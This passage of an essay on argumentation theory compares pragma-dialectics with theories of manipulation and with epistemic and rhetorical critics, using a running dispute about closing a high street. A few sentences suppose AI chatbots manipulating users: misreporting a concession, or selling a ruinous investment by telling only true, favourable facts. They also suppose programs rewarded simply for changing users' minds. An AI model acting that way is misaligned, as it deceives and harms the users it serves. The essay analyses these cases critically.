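| Mutual commitments | Both parties argue under the court's rules of evidence | Neither researcher has accepted that courts settle questions about burn marks |
| Soundness conditions | Met, if the lawyer reports the finding correctly and answers any rebuttal | Not met |
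| Verdict | Sound | Breach of the argument scheme rule |

The researcher and the lawyer have different aims, but the verdict on their moves changes because of the institutional constraints and the commitments that come with them. The insured party is committed to the court's rules of evidence even if it never said that it accepts them. As van Eemeren and Garssen point out, people can generally take part in a strongly conventional activity such as a civil lawsuit only if they know and respect its starting points.

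The same norm applies in both settings, that a speaker must apply an appropriate argument scheme correctly, but the criterion for correct application differs. The civil judge has to end the dispute and may know little about fires, so it makes sense to rely on a court that has already heard the evidence. The researchers are arguing about that evidence, and the court's finding gives the doubting colleague nothing new to test. If the criminal court had found only that an accident was unlikely, both speakers would be misreporting its finding, and both appeals would be fallacies.

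Settings also differ in which critical questions people may ask. Van Eemeren and Garssen say that asking whether a witness is reliable is appropriate in a criminal trial but not in an academic debate. The claim about academic debate is probably too sweeping, because researchers sometimes have reason to suspect that a colleague invented data, but it does fit the usual practice of examining the data before the person.

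### When a convention conflicts with a rule

The civil court's convention in this example only defines what counts as proof, but other conventions change people's rights and duties. *Reasonableness in Context* discusses doctors' duty to present the available treatments with the evidence for and against each. The burden-of-proof rule requires people to defend a standpoint only when asked, but the doctor should give this evidence even to a patient who has raised no doubts. The paper accepts the extra duty as reasonable. A critical discussion presupposes that both parties are competent in the subject, but the patient usually isn't, and the duty helps make up for this.

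The paper assesses time limits on legal appeals differently, regarding them as unreasonable by the standards of a critical discussion but defensible in law. Once the limit has passed, the winner of a trial no longer has to defend the position that won. This gives people certainty about their rights but does not test whether the position was correct. A lawyer who refuses to reopen the case after the deadline is acting properly as a lawyer, but the refusal is no reason to think that the winner was right.

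### Charges of inconsistency

Suppose Ben has not yet accepted the trial as evidence. Anna proposes it as a starting point, and he replies, "Last spring you wrote to the newspaper that one summer's takings prove nothing."

Van Eemeren and Houtlosser note that Ben doesn't have to give Anna a reason for rejecting a starting point. But giving one is usually wise, because people see little use in arguing with someone who refuses common ground without explanation. Pointing out an inconsistency on Anna's part can be a sound and very strong reason. It can also derail into *tu quoque* ("you too"), the fallacy of rejecting what people say because it conflicts with what they said or did on another occasion. Whether Ben's charge is sound depends on what counts as an inconsistency, whether actions count as well as words, and which earlier occasions are relevant.

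Anna could deny that there is any inconsistency, since the trial may be fair evidence without proving anything. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser want the parties themselves to agree on what they mean by a logical or pragmatic inconsistency and then work out together whether the two statements qualify.

It is harder to tell what people's actions commit them to. If Anna proposes to assume that shoppers can manage without cars, Ben might answer that she drives to the high street every Saturday herself. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser distinguish avowed commitments, which people take on by asserting something, from contextual commitments, which others assume to be inherent in the situation. Any commitment implied by Anna's driving is contextual, so she can reject it, perhaps by explaining that she has a bad knee. It binds her only if she and Ben agree that her driving implies that shoppers can't manage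 without cars.

They concede that action theory has no decisive criteria for what an action commits a person to. Their solution lets hypocrites escape easily by withholding agreement. Contracts and legal procedures make this harder by settling beforehand what certain actions imply. If Anna had signed a pledge not to drive into the town centre, she could hardly treat her Saturday drives as irrelevant.

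Then there is the question of which occasions count. People adopt starting points for the sake of a particular discussion, and van Eemeren and Houtlosser hold that they are free to adopt the opposite ones in another. They may not accept and deny the same starting point within one critical discussion. A single critical discussion can extend over several exchanges, as when a reader replies to a newspaper article a week later. Separate exchanges belong together if they meet four conditions:

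- They aim to resolve the same difference of opinion.
- The same procedural starting points apply, such as the discussion rules.
- The parties start from the same facts and values, apart from the starting point in dispute.
- The person accused of inconsistency held the same position and had the same role in the earlier exchange.

Ben's charge may well be sound if Anna's letter was already defending the closure, against a reader who had cited one poor summer in another town. If she was writing about visitor numbers at the swimming pool, her letter addressed a separate difference of opinion and the charge is a *tu quoque*. The charge is also a *tu quoque* if she was arguing the opposite side of the high street question in a debating club.

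The swimming pool verdict seems strict, because someone who thinks one summer's figures are worthless at the pool should be able to explain why they are worth something in the high street. But Ben can ask her what makes the high street different, and the trial remains a possible starting point while she answers.

The requirement that the other facts and values be the same is harder to apply. Read literally, it would exclude nearly any two conversations held a month apart, since somebody will have learned something in between, so the analyst has to decide which changes matter.

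### The straw man

To apply the standpoint rule, the analyst compares the standpoint the attacker attributes to someone with the one that person holds. Van Eemeren lists several ways to misrepresent a standpoint. The attacker may quote words out of context, oversimplify them or exaggerate them. He may also attribute a fictitious standpoint by invoking the views of the opponent's group, inventing an opponent, or emphatically asserting its opposite. Ben would be doing the last of these if he declared, "I for one want disabled people to be able to reach the shops", as though Anna had said otherwise.

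Suppose Ben says instead, "Anna wants cars out of the town, so how will my mother get to the hospital?" The analyst checks Anna's own words in context and finds that she wants to close only the high street. The analyst then works out which claim Ben's objection applies to. If the hospital is across town, the objection works only against a town-wide ban, so he has attacked a standpoint that Anna doesn't hold. If the only entrance to the hospital is on the high street, the objection also applies to her real proposal, so he has described her view carelessly but still attacked it.

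The sound counterpart is a fair restatement of the other party's view. Ben may also argue that her proposal would have a certain consequence, such as closing the high street sending more traffic past the school. He is then making a prediction that she can dispute, not claiming that she wants the traffic there.

The setting affects this comparison too, because people are sometimes held to positions they haven't stated. *Reasonableness in Context* takes an example from Dima Mohammed's study of Prime Minister's Question Time in the British House of Commons. Members of parliament there can be held to their party's manifesto and to positions its leaders have taken, though with varying degrees of justification. Van Eemeren counts attacking someone for the views of their group as a form of straw man, but in this setting it can be sound.

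The norm still holds if, as the paper proposes, we take it to forbid attacks on standpoints to which the other party can't be held committed. If Anna were a councillor whose party had promised a car-free town in its manifesto, Ben could challenge her on that promise in the council chamber. His challenge would be much harder to justify if its only basis were a remark by another member of her party.

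### Where the analyst's judgement remains

Many disputes about derailment can be settled by checking facts, such as what the minutes record or what a manifesto promised. In other cases, the procedure at least shows where two analysts disagree. They may agree on what Ben conceded and disagree only about whether Anna was using his concession as a premise or trying to end the discussion.

Reconstruction leaves the most room for judgement. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser acknowledge that the text, the context and background knowledge sometimes don't provide enough evidence for a full reconstruction. Analysts then choose the reading that does most justice to the purposes of a critical discussion, and van Eemeren and Houtlosser admit that such choices "remain, in fact, arbitrary". The choice can determine whether a move is judged to be derailed. A charitable analyst might take Ben's "out of the town"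 as loose talk for "out of the high street", which would remove part of the evidence for a straw man. Considering what Ben stands to gain from the exaggeration may help, but it can't establish what he meant.

Derailed moves are harder to identify in informal settings, because nobody has written down the conventions. Van Eemeren and Garssen say that friends who are chatting generally start from what they learned at home, at school or in a profession. Two friends may have learned different things, and an analyst can't look up which criteria they share.

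The list of soundness conditions is also unfinished. Twenty years after van Eemeren and Houtlosser complained of missing criteria, van Eemeren and Garssen wrote that researchers still had to formulate the conditions for the various types of manoeuvre and adapt them to the activity types in which people use them. Until someone does this for a given move and setting, analysts have to propose their own conditions and defend them against anyone who would draw the line elsewhere.

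## Is a derailed move the same as a manipulative one?

When Anna misreports what Ben conceded, an analyst with the minutes can show that she broke a discussion rule. Ben may also accuse her of manipulating him. The two charges often go together, but an honest speaker can break a rule by mistake, and a careful manipulator can avoid breaking any.

### What philosophers mean by manipulation

People usually distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion, but philosophers disagree about how to define it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), Robert Noggle sorts their accounts into three rough families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

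Taken literally, "bypassing reason" describes subliminal advertising as people imagine it, but not guilt trips or most other things people call manipulation. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) more usefully define manipulation as hidden influence, which works in a way the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition covers misdirection but not nagging, since a parent whose teenager keeps nagging for a new phone knows exactly what is going on. Some theorists reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, but the teenager's intention is just as obvious.

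On the trickery account, a manipulator gets someone to adopt something faulty, such as a false belief, an emotion that doesn't fit the situation, or a bad reason. Claudia Mills (1995) gives the version closest to fallacy theory, in which the manipulator offers "bad reasons, disguised as good, or faulty arguments, disguised as sound", and knows that they are bad. Without the requirement that the manipulator know this, her description would also fit a disguised fallacy, which is a derailed move worded so that people can mistake it for its sound counterpart.

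The pressure account covers cases in which the influence isn't disguised. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King (1986) describe a doctor who makes clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. Most philosophers who discuss such cases claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation.

Several writers therefore say that manipulation is either trickery or pressure, which leaves open what the two have in common. Noggle suggests that both work by inducing a mistake, since people who give in to manipulative pressure act against their better judgement. Shlomo Cohen (2025) denies that manipulation can be defined by necessary and sufficient conditions. He thinks that cases resemble the clearest examples of manipulation to varying degrees, with no sharp boundary.

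The discussion rules cover much trickery and pressure. Van Eemeren lists threats and appeals to pity under the freedom rule, as ways of pressuring the other party. A doctor whose displeasure stops a patient from voicing doubts would break that rule. Anna's false claim about Ben's concession is also trickery if she knows it is false. But no rule forbids hidden influence as such, because the rules concern how the parties conduct the discussion, not whether they notice what is influencing them.

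### Warnings, threats and hidden aims

Some argumentation theorists judge whether persuasion is manipulative by how much freedom the speaker leaves the listener. In *The Enthymeme Between Persuasion And Argumentation*, Nettel (2010) imagines a school director who shows parents figures on smoking and lung cancer, along with data on how children perform at school after a parent has fallen seriously ill. This plays on the parents' emotions, but Nettel does not consider it manipulation because the director gives good reasons, has no control over whether smokers fall ill, and isn't acting solely for a hidden benefit.

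Nettel would call the speech a threat if the bad consequences depended on the speaker's will. Anna gives a warning if she tells the shopkeepers that an out-of-town mall will take their customers unless the high street becomes more pleasant. She makes a threat if she promises to organise a boycott of any shop whose owner objects. The freedom rule supports this distinction, because the boycott gives the owners a reason to keep quiet but no reason to think Anna is right.

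The condition about hidden benefits is different. Suppose the director doesn't care about the parents' health and only wants to win a prize for the healthiest school. Her figures and words could stay the same, so the verdict under the discussion rules would be the same. But on Nettel's account, her hidden aim would at least count against her.

Nettel later developed this distinction with Georges Roque. As Hugh Breakey (2023) reports in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, they describe manipulation as an intentional strategy that combines dissimulation with constraint. Dissimulation means hiding one's real agenda or the means one will use to pursue it. Constraint can include omitting relevant reasons and alternatives. Nettel and Roque don't worry about the persuasive power of argument, because reasonable arguments persuade people with their acceptance and consent. Breakey broadly agrees,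 but thinks a speaker can give reasonable arguments and still manipulate by withholding other information.

### Fallacies without manipulation

If Anna misremembers Ben's concession, she derails the discussion without trying to trick or pressure anyone. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst allowed for this in 1992, when they wrote that committing a fallacy is not automatically unethical conduct. John Biro and Harvey Siegel quote the passage in Houtlosser and van Rees's collection *Considering Pragma-Dialectics* (2006).

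How far this separates fallacies from manipulation depends on how manipulation is defined. Mills requires the speaker to know that the reasons are bad, so by that definition Anna did not manipulate. Others require the reasons to actually be bad, whatever the speaker thinks of them, which brings her honest mistake closer to manipulation.

Michael Klenk (2022) offers a third possibility, that manipulators are negligent. They influence people without caring whether their method shows those people any reasons to do or think what the manipulator wants. On Klenk's account, Anna isn't manipulative if she checked her notes before the meeting but the notes were wrong. She breaks the same rule but is manipulative if she never cared what Ben had said, as long as "we all agreed" worked on the audience.

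Klenk's account may be the easiest to apply to a computer program because it doesn't require anyone to have planned a deception. Developers seem negligent in this sense if they reward a program whenever users change their minds and never examine the reasons it gives them. The program's individual arguments might still be good.

### True facts, carefully chosen

Manipulation without a fallacy is harder for pragma-dialectics to handle. Suppose Anna knows that the department store sent its regular customers discount vouchers for five of the eight good Saturdays. She is sure hardly anyone used them, but she expects Ben to credit the vouchers with the rise in takings, so she doesn't mention them. Everything she does say is true and relevant, and she sincerely believes the closure helped.

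Breakey calls this "rational manipulation" and gives five conditions for it:

- The speaker wants to persuade someone of a claim.
- The speaker believes that the claim is true and justified.
- The speaker knows a true fact that the listener might take as important evidence against it.
- The speaker deliberately leaves the fact out, out of concern that it would mislead the listener.
- The listener has no compelling reason to expect this.

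Breakey's case against it rests on Ben's autonomy. Anna's speech persuades partly because she seems to be giving a full and frank account, and Ben hasn't agreed to anything less. Her method would stop working if she told him about it. She has also decided for him which evidence he can be trusted with. Even if his new belief is true, the first person to mention the vouchers may overturn it, along with his trust in Anna.

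Someone might object that Ben is responsible for his own beliefs and could look into the trial himself, but Breakey answers that Ben doesn't know he is missing anything. That seems right for the vouchers, which only the store's regular customers received. The answer would be weak if the missing fact were a heatwave that everybody remembered, and Breakey agrees that leaving out what the listener already knows is not plausibly manipulation.

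If Anna has broken a discussion rule, it is probably the argument scheme rule. Her evidence bears on her standpoint, she hasn't claimed any agreement that doesn't exist, and she hasn't evaded the burden of proof, because nobody has asked about vouchers. But she is arguing from cause to effect, and an obvious critical question is whether something else raised the takings. If the vouchers did, she can't answer that question satisfactorily, and her argument breaks the rule whatever her motive was.

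An analyst can therefore use the rules to fault selective evidence when the missing fact undermines the argument. But if Anna is right that the vouchers made no difference, the question has a satisfactory answer and her argument is sound, even though she has still controlled what Ben gets to consider. Breakey would call this manipulation, while an analyst who applied the ten rules would find nothing wrong.

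This gap arises because a critical discussion leaves it mainly to Ben, as the antagonist, to raise what counts against Anna. Even without knowing about the vouchers, he could ask whether anything else might have brought in customers, though a less experienced antagonist may never do so. If Ben did ask, Anna would have to mention the vouchers or evade the defence she owes him.

Some settings close the gap by changing the soundness conditions. A doctor who has to present the evidence for and against each treatment can't omit an unfavourable trial just because the patient didn't ask about it. In court, jurors know that lawyers may leave information out, so Breakey finds no rational manipulation there. Problems arise when people understand the setting differently. Someone who buys a car from a close friend may expect to hear about its faults, while the friend thinks that selling cars is just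 a job. Breakey holds that the friend can manipulate the buyer even if the friend thinks the sales role is obvious.

His account can be hard to apply in practice. It exempts speakers who omit a fact because time is short, or because they want to keep a red herring out of the discussion and don't care about winning. Anna could leave out the vouchers for either reason and use the same words she would use to manipulate Ben, so an analyst with a perfect transcript might be unable to tell which she was doing. The length of the conversation can help, since lack of time is a poor excuse after two hours. The discussion rules avoid most of this uncertainty about motive, but they miss some of the cases that Ben would have good reason to resent.

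### Framing and sheer volume

Framing raises a similar problem even when no information is missing. Noggle notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that some evidence suggests patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% of patients survive it than if they hear that 10% die. The two figures are equivalent, and a surgeon has to mention one of them first.

Some defenders of "nudges", subtle influences that steer people towards better choices, argue that because some frame is inevitable, choosing one deliberately isn't manipulative. Noggle replies that passengers on a crowded subway car can't help bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle a job applicant to bump a rival out of the door just before it closes. This is a good reply, though it doesn't establish that the surgeon is manipulating anyone. Noggle reports no consensus on which psychological mechanisms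 make a nudge manipulative.

Under the discussion rules, the surgeon may use either figure. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser treat the choice of wording as an ordinary part of strategic manoeuvring, and Breakey also excludes framing from rational manipulation. The rules do apply when the wording contains a premise the other party hasn't accepted. Van Eemeren lists unfair use of presuppositions as a breach of the starting point rule. If Anna asks, "When will the council stop driving shoppers away?", anyone who answers with a date has accepted that the council is driving shoppers away.

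Volume is harder to assess because the rules apply to individual moves. Suppose Anna sends Ben two hundred true and relevant claims the night before the meeting. None breaks a rule by itself, but he can't check them all by morning.

The freedom rule might cover this, since two hundred claims could silence Ben as effectively as Trudeau's joke silenced Hees, but that would stretch the rule a long way. A thorough planning report may also contain two hundred claims, and Ben can ask for another week to read it. Anna would breach the rule much more clearly if she refused him the week. She would also break the closure rule if she announced at the meeting that she must be right because he had failed to answer 190 of her points.

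Theories of manipulation can address the volume of claims more directly. Michael Cholbi (2014) observes that wearing down people's resistance to temptation may lead them to form intentions that don't reflect their considered values. If Ben gives in because he is exhausted, that would explain what went wrong even if all two hundred claims were good.

### Greed and God in the Nigeria letters

Fraudulent e-mails that offer strangers a share of a fortune are plainly manipulative, but theorists disagree about which parts are fallacious. Manfred Kienpointner analysed 97 of these e-mails for his chapter in Houtlosser and van Rees's collection and found that 77 appealed mainly to greed, 15 to pity and 5 to religious authority. Those that appealed to pity often came from supposedly dying people who wanted a stranger to give their money to charity.

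The writers also tried to make an implausible offer look respectable. Some admitted the letter would come as a surprise, and a few assured the reader that it wasn't a hoax. One linked to a real news report of a plane crash that had supposedly killed a rich client. Kienpointner points out that a real crash doesn't prove the client was on board, let alone that the writer will pay anybody.

Kienpointner calls the appeal to greed "fallacious and clearly manipulative" because the writers know their readers will lose money. This goes further than van Eemeren, who doesn't count playing on greed as a fallacy in itself.

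Van Eemeren seems right about greed itself. If somebody really had a legal fortune to transfer and would pay a 20% commission, the money would be a relevant reason to help. The letters are manipulative because the money doesn't exist. Kienpointner's explanation also depends on what the writers know, and that dependence supports the charge of manipulation better than the charge of fallacy.

The lie doesn't settle the matter either, because none of the ten rules, as van Eemeren words them, forbids false statements as such. They require the writer to defend the claim about the money if the reader doubts it, and forbid presenting it as something the reader has already accepted. A writer who is ready to "prove" the lie with forged documents is clearly using trickery, but it is much harder to say which rule the lie breaks.

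By contrast, van Eemeren counts Mr Chris's appeal to divine revelation as a fallacy, one that readers may overlook among other religious appeals that aren't necessarily fallacious. It would be a fallacy even if Mr Chris were sincere and had really dreamt the name. In that case he would be derailing the discussion without trying to deceive anyone.

Kienpointner's collection also shows that reading a single letter may not be enough to detect a deception. In August 2004, a sender calling herself Mariam Abacha offered 20% of 21.5 million dollars. By October she was offering 30% of 28.6 million, and the following May, 30% of 300 million in diamonds. Other senders used nearly identical letters under different names. Someone who received only one of these letters couldn't have noticed the inconsistencies, however carefully they examined its arguments.

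### What the law tests for

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2025) doubts that anyone can define the everyday concept of manipulation precisely, but he still proposes a legal right against some forms of it. He thinks an approximate definition is enough if it picks out the forms that governments should regulate. Noggle discusses this proposal in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

The European Union's AI Act (2024) also covers only some forms of manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, with the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The prohibition applies only if the distortion appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to make one they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely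 to.

Article 5(1)(a) combines tests of concealment, purpose and harm, but has no separate test of the quality of the reasons. A chatbot that falsely told Ben "you agreed that the trial was a success" would break the starting point rule, but it would hardly fall under the article if the worst result was that he stopped objecting to a few car-free Saturdays. A chatbot that sold him a ruinous investment by telling him only true and favourable facts might break none of the ten rules if he never asked the right question. Under the Act, that case would depend on whether selecting facts this way counted as a manipulative or deceptive technique and how far it had impaired his ability to make an informed decision.

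## Why should these rules define reasonableness?

A speaker can follow all ten rules and still manipulate the other party. Several critics think the rules also fail to separate reasonable argument from unreasonable, which is what van Eemeren and Grootendorst designed them to do. Epistemologists, who study what makes beliefs justified, object that the theory lets the parties decide too much for themselves, while some scholars of rhetoric think it should let them decide more.

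### Two people who share a falsehood

Suppose Anna and Ben have both heard that Westbrook, a nearby town, closed its high street and saw takings rise by a fifth. The rumour is false, because Westbrook never closed its high street, but neither of them has checked. They accept it as common ground, and Anna argues by analogy that a closure would raise takings in their own town too. Ben asks whether the towns differ in size, parking or kinds of shop. She answers every question accurately, and he drops his doubt.

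Neither has broken a rule. Both accepted the premise, the critical questions about the analogy all got satisfactory answers, and Ben withdrew his doubt after a successful defence. But his new belief that the closure will help trade is based on something that never happened.

The problem is that Ben had no good reason to believe the story, not simply that it was false. Siegel and Biro (2010), in *The pragma-dialectician's dilemma*, accept that people can be justified in believing something false. Ben might have been justified, for example, if a reliable newspaper had printed the story by mistake.

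John Biro and Harvey Siegel first raised this objection in 1992. They hold that a good argument's premises adequately support its conclusion. *A pragma-dialectical response to objectivist epistemic challenges* (Garssen and van Laar, 2010) quotes their example of two voters who agree that the most handsome candidate should win, discuss by the rules who that is, and settle on candidate C. *Rationality, Reasonableness, And Critical Rationalism* (Siegel and Biro, 2006) gives another example, in which one of two white racists plans to vote for a black candidate who reminds him of his father. The other racist brings up their shared prejudice about black people's abilities, and the first man changes his mind. The prejudice resolves their disagreement but gives neither of them a good reason for the result.

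In *The Epistemic/Epistemological Theory of Argument*, Lumer makes the same criticism of every theory that treats consensus as the proper outcome of argument. If the rules aren't tied to epistemological standards, people who follow them may agree on false and unjustified beliefs.

Garssen and van Laar accept that the two voters have argued properly. They reply that people most need argument when they have no agreed way of telling which claims are true, and that an analyst who could veto the parties' premises would be replacing their opinion with his own fallible one. They therefore leave the various disciplines to check premises, and even allow that handsomeness might turn out to indicate political strength. They also argue that this does not make the theory relativistic, because the same norms apply to every discussion and only the starting points vary. The parties can always question a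 starting point in a separate discussion.

This reply shows that the theory does more than describe how people reach agreement. But *Question of Truth*, another contribution to the debate, complains that Garssen and van Laar were refuting "what nobody denied". Siegel and Biro themselves answer that any proposed standard is normative, and that the dispute is over whether this is the right one. On that question, Garssen and van Laar concede that a critical discussion is meant to show whether a standpoint holds up against an antagonist with particular starting points, which they distinguish from whether it is acceptable "as such".

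Siegel and Biro rightly say that this concedes their main point. The result of a discussion can still be useful to people who share its starting points. Someone who accepts everything Anna and Ben took for granted learns from their discussion that the case for closure withstood Ben's questions. But anyone who knows that Westbrook never closed its street learns nothing from it about whether closure works.

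### Bad reasoning that both parties accept

Biro and Siegel's objection also covers faulty inferences. Suppose two gamblers see a roulette ball land on red ten times in a row and agree that black is due. This is the gambler's fallacy, since earlier spins don't affect the next one.

Pragma-dialecticians have a stronger answer here. Garssen and van Laar require argument schemes, like the rules themselves, to have problem validity, which agreement alone can't provide. In *A Reaction to Critique from the Epistemological Sidelines*, Garssen (2023) says that parties who overlook a flaw in the reasoning reach only a "quasi-resolution". He adds that people almost always discover this in hindsight, or an outsider does.

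It is less clear what makes the gamblers' scheme defective on this view. Garssen and van Laar say they assess schemes by how far they promote criticism, not by their epistemic worth. But the gamblers could criticise each other at length over whether there were really ten reds and still be reasoning badly.

Siegel and Biro show why the amount of criticism isn't enough. Suppose someone claims that Amsterdam is the most crowded city in Europe. One critic replies that it has the lowest population density of any European city, and another that it has many beautiful canals. The first reply, if true, is a serious objection, but the second isn't an objection. We can tell this only by considering how well each reply supports rejecting the claim. David Botting similarly argues that resolving disputes "on the merits" already involves an epistemic norm. He seems right, and his point helps the theory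 by explaining why the gamblers haven't resolved anything.

But if an outsider can overrule both gamblers about an inference, why can't they overrule Anna and Ben about Westbrook? Garssen replies that no theory of argumentation has criteria for infallibly identifying true or justified beliefs. Requiring infallibility is too strict, since the critical questions about inferences are fallible too. A better reason for leaving the premise to others is that people who study town centres are more qualified to check the Westbrook story than people who study argument. But that doesn't justify calling the conclusion reasonable before anyone has checked the story.

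The division also depends on how Anna words her case. If she cites a retail expert for the Westbrook story, the argument scheme rule applies and Ben can ask whether the expert is qualified. If they both simply believe the story, no rule requires either of them to check it.

### The appeal to critical rationalism

Garssen and van Laar base their position on the theory's critical rationalism, a philosophy associated with Karl Popper. They use the Münchhausen trilemma to argue against "justificationism", the principle that we should seek a sufficient justification for everything we believe. Someone who has to justify every reason with a further reason can go on for ever without finishing, argue in a circle and prove nothing, or abandon the principle by declaring at some point that no more support is needed.

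In a critical discussion, the protagonist can stop arguing once they reach something the antagonist accepts. Garssen and van Laar therefore describe argumentation as dealing with a particular person's criticism, without trying to find a firm foundation.

Siegel and Biro reply that a chain of justification can stop without being arbitrary. For example, someone might believe that the Netherlands lost the 2010 World Cup final to Spain because they watched the match, read about it and heard people discussing it. Somebody could challenge that evidence, but the belief is justified unless there is a good reason to challenge it, such as conflicting news reports or signs of a hoax. Siegel and Biro don't claim to have solved the philosophical problem of where justification ends, but their example shows that a belief can be justified without being certain.

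Both sides therefore let arguers stop defending a premise before it is certain. In pragma-dialectics, Anna may stop when Ben doesn't challenge her premise. For Siegel and Biro, she may stop only when the premise has adequate evidence. Ben never challenged the Westbrook story, but it was a rumour nobody had checked, so it was a poor premise to stop at.

Siegel (2024), in *Arguing About Arguing with Arguments*, raises a further difficulty. Popper wrote that "there are no such things as good positive reasons". If he was right, even a devastating criticism gives nobody a good reason to reject a claim, because that reason would itself be a positive one. The closure rule, which requires protagonists to retract a standpoint after a failed defence, would then be hard to justify.

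Garssen says that a successfully defended standpoint has only survived a test, which doesn't make it justified. Siegel asks why anyone should care about surviving the test if it gives no reason to believe the standpoint. His objection seems decisive against the strict Popperian position, but the ten rules require only the milder view that anyone may be mistaken, which Siegel shares. The freedom rule, for example, helps people resolve their differences whether or not there are positive reasons to believe a standpoint.

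Siegel also thinks that resolving disagreements is too narrow an aim, because people argue to inquire and discover as well. Garssen's theory allows for an implicit dialogue, so a researcher working alone might be answering an imagined critic. This explains how people test a hypothesis better than how they find one. If Anna and Ben had no opinion about closing the street and were trying to decide what to investigate, the rules would give them little guidance.

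### Audience and character

Biro and Siegel worry that a theory centred on agreement will reduce to rhetoric. Christopher Tindale and Michael Leff, who approach argument through rhetoric, object that pragma-dialectics subordinates the audience and the speaker's character to a procedure. Speakers may adapt to their listeners, but the rules alone determine whether the result is reasonable.

Suppose Anna tells the shopkeepers, "I've had my bakery on this street for thirty years, and I wouldn't risk it on a scheme I didn't believe in." If that is her entire defence, a pragma-dialectical analyst may say that she is parading her own qualities instead of giving reasons. But the shopkeepers know from experience that she is careful and honest, and she has her own money at stake. They also have no time to check the trial figures. A scholar of rhetoric could reasonably say that her character helps make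 her case a good one for this audience.

Houtlosser and van Eemeren (2008), in *Rhetoric in a dialectical framework*, answer that strategic manoeuvring already includes rhetorical aims alongside dialectical ones. A conference paper, *Fallacies And Context-Dependence* (2006), adds that arguers can't avoid such manoeuvring. Under the theory, Anna's record can also count as a sign that her judgement is sound. Ben can test this by asking what running a bakery has taught her about traffic.

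This answers the complaint that pragma-dialectics ignores the audience. It doesn't remove the subordination, because Ben can still demand a defence when everyone else in the room trusts her. That seems right, because if an audience's approval were enough, Mr Chris's appeal to divine revelation would become a good argument whenever a reader believed it. Tindale could reply that only a reasonable audience counts. He would then have to explain what makes an audience reasonable, and the answer would surely include a willingness to hear doubts and ask for reasons.

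The objection is more persuasive when listeners can't check the evidence themselves. A speaker's character may then be the best evidence they have, and an analyst who examines character mainly for signs of a fallacy is likely to undervalue it.

### Moving from one kind of dialogue to another

Walton's rival theory, developed partly with Krabbe, explains many fallacies as illicit shifts between kinds of dialogue. People may start by trying to persuade each other and then slip into a negotiation or a quarrel. Žagar (2018), in *Between fallacies and more fallacies?*, describes how Walton decides whether such a shift is illicit. The analyst identifies the original dialogue and the new one, then judges the shift by the goals and standards of the original. The analyst also considers whether the new dialogue helps or blocks those goals and whether the participants agreed to the shift.

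Suppose Ben says at the meeting that closing the street would hurt trade, and Anna answers, "Drop your objection and I'll get the council to keep your loading bay." On Walton's account, she has moved from persuasion to negotiation without asking Ben. The shift is illicit because her offer doesn't help establish whether closure would hurt trade, and it may end discussion of that question.

A pragma-dialectical analyst would also call the offer a fallacy, but for a different reason. If Anna presents the loading bay as a defence of her standpoint, she breaks the relevance rule, because the bay has no bearing on whether closure helps trade.

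Suppose Anna and Ben agree to stop arguing about trade and try to make a deal. Walton would allow the shift, and the same offer would then be an ordinary move in a negotiation. The offer would also be acceptable in pragma-dialectics, because Anna is no longer using it to defend a claim about trade. They may reach a settlement, but they won't have resolved their difference of opinion.

The theories can diverge if Anna then threatens to have the loading bay removed. Walton regards threats as typical of negotiation, so he could accept this one. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser think he confuses what is usual in a setting with what is reasonable there. They would ask whether the threat stops Ben from voicing his doubts. If it does, then on their view Ben's agreement to negotiate doesn't make it reasonable.

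They would be right to ask, because people often agree to negotiate with someone who has power over them. But Walton's account has its own advantage, which is that it draws attention to the moment when the subject changed. Ben might well notice that the offer was generous but not that nobody had answered him.

### Could an institution license anything?

Van Eemeren and Houtlosser keep the norms fixed but let some criteria vary with the activity type. A critic may suspect that this gives institutions too much power. If a court can decide what counts as proof, perhaps a town council can decide that whatever its chair says is proof.

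*Fallacies And Context-Dependence* defends fixed norms by pointing out that we can't compare two appeals to authority unless we already know what a good one would be. The paper recommends accounting for context while reconstructing the discussion, before evaluating it. If a meeting has time for only two topics, for example, excluding a third may be justified. The analyst should interpret the norm for that situation without changing it.

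The paper concludes that no move can be fallacious in one context and sound in another, because the context helps to determine which move it is. The lawyer and the fire researcher who both cite a criminal court's finding would therefore be making different moves with the same words. This keeps the norms universal, but it doesn't answer the critic, who can now object that an institution could make anything acceptable by turning it into a different move.

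Suppose the council adopts a standing order that the chair's statements about trade are common ground and that nobody may dispute them. The chair says that closure raises takings, and Anna uses this as a premise. The starting point rule is worded as before and still forbids her to present anything as common ground that isn't. But the council's definition of "common ground" now includes the chair's claim, so Anna doesn't break the rule by using it, and the rule no longer protects Ben.

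A better answer is to test whether the convention serves the purpose of a critical discussion, as *Reasonableness in Context* does with doctors' duties and legal deadlines. A civil court that treats an earlier criminal finding as proof still lets the other side rebut it. The council's standing order prevents any rebuttal, and would do so even if every councillor had voted for it. Anna may be following the council's procedure correctly, but that can't make her argument reasonable, because the procedure doesn't test her standpoint.

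With that addition, the reply refutes the claim that an institution could license anything, but it doesn't set an exact limit. A council that allows each speaker three minutes also prevents some criticism, and analysts could reasonably disagree about when a time limit is too short for a fair test.

### Which verdicts change?

The choice of theory makes no difference to many concrete moves. The table gives the verdicts that each theory would probably support.

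| Move | Pragma-dialectics | Siegel and Biro's epistemic theory | Walton's dialogue theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna claims a concession that Ben never made | Fallacy | Bad argument, because the premise is false | Fault in a persuasion dialogue |
| Two gamblers agree that black is due | Fallacy, leading to a quasi-resolution | Bad argument | Faulty reasoning |
| Anna and Ben rely on the Westbrook rumour | No fallacy | Bad argument | Probably no fault, since both accept the premise |
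| Anna gives excellent figures but forbids Ben to question them | Fallacy | Good argument in a badly run discussion | Fault in a persuasion dialogue |
| Anna threatens Ben's loading bay after they have agreed to negotiate | Fallacy if it stops him from voicing doubts | No support for any claim about trade | Possibly legitimate |

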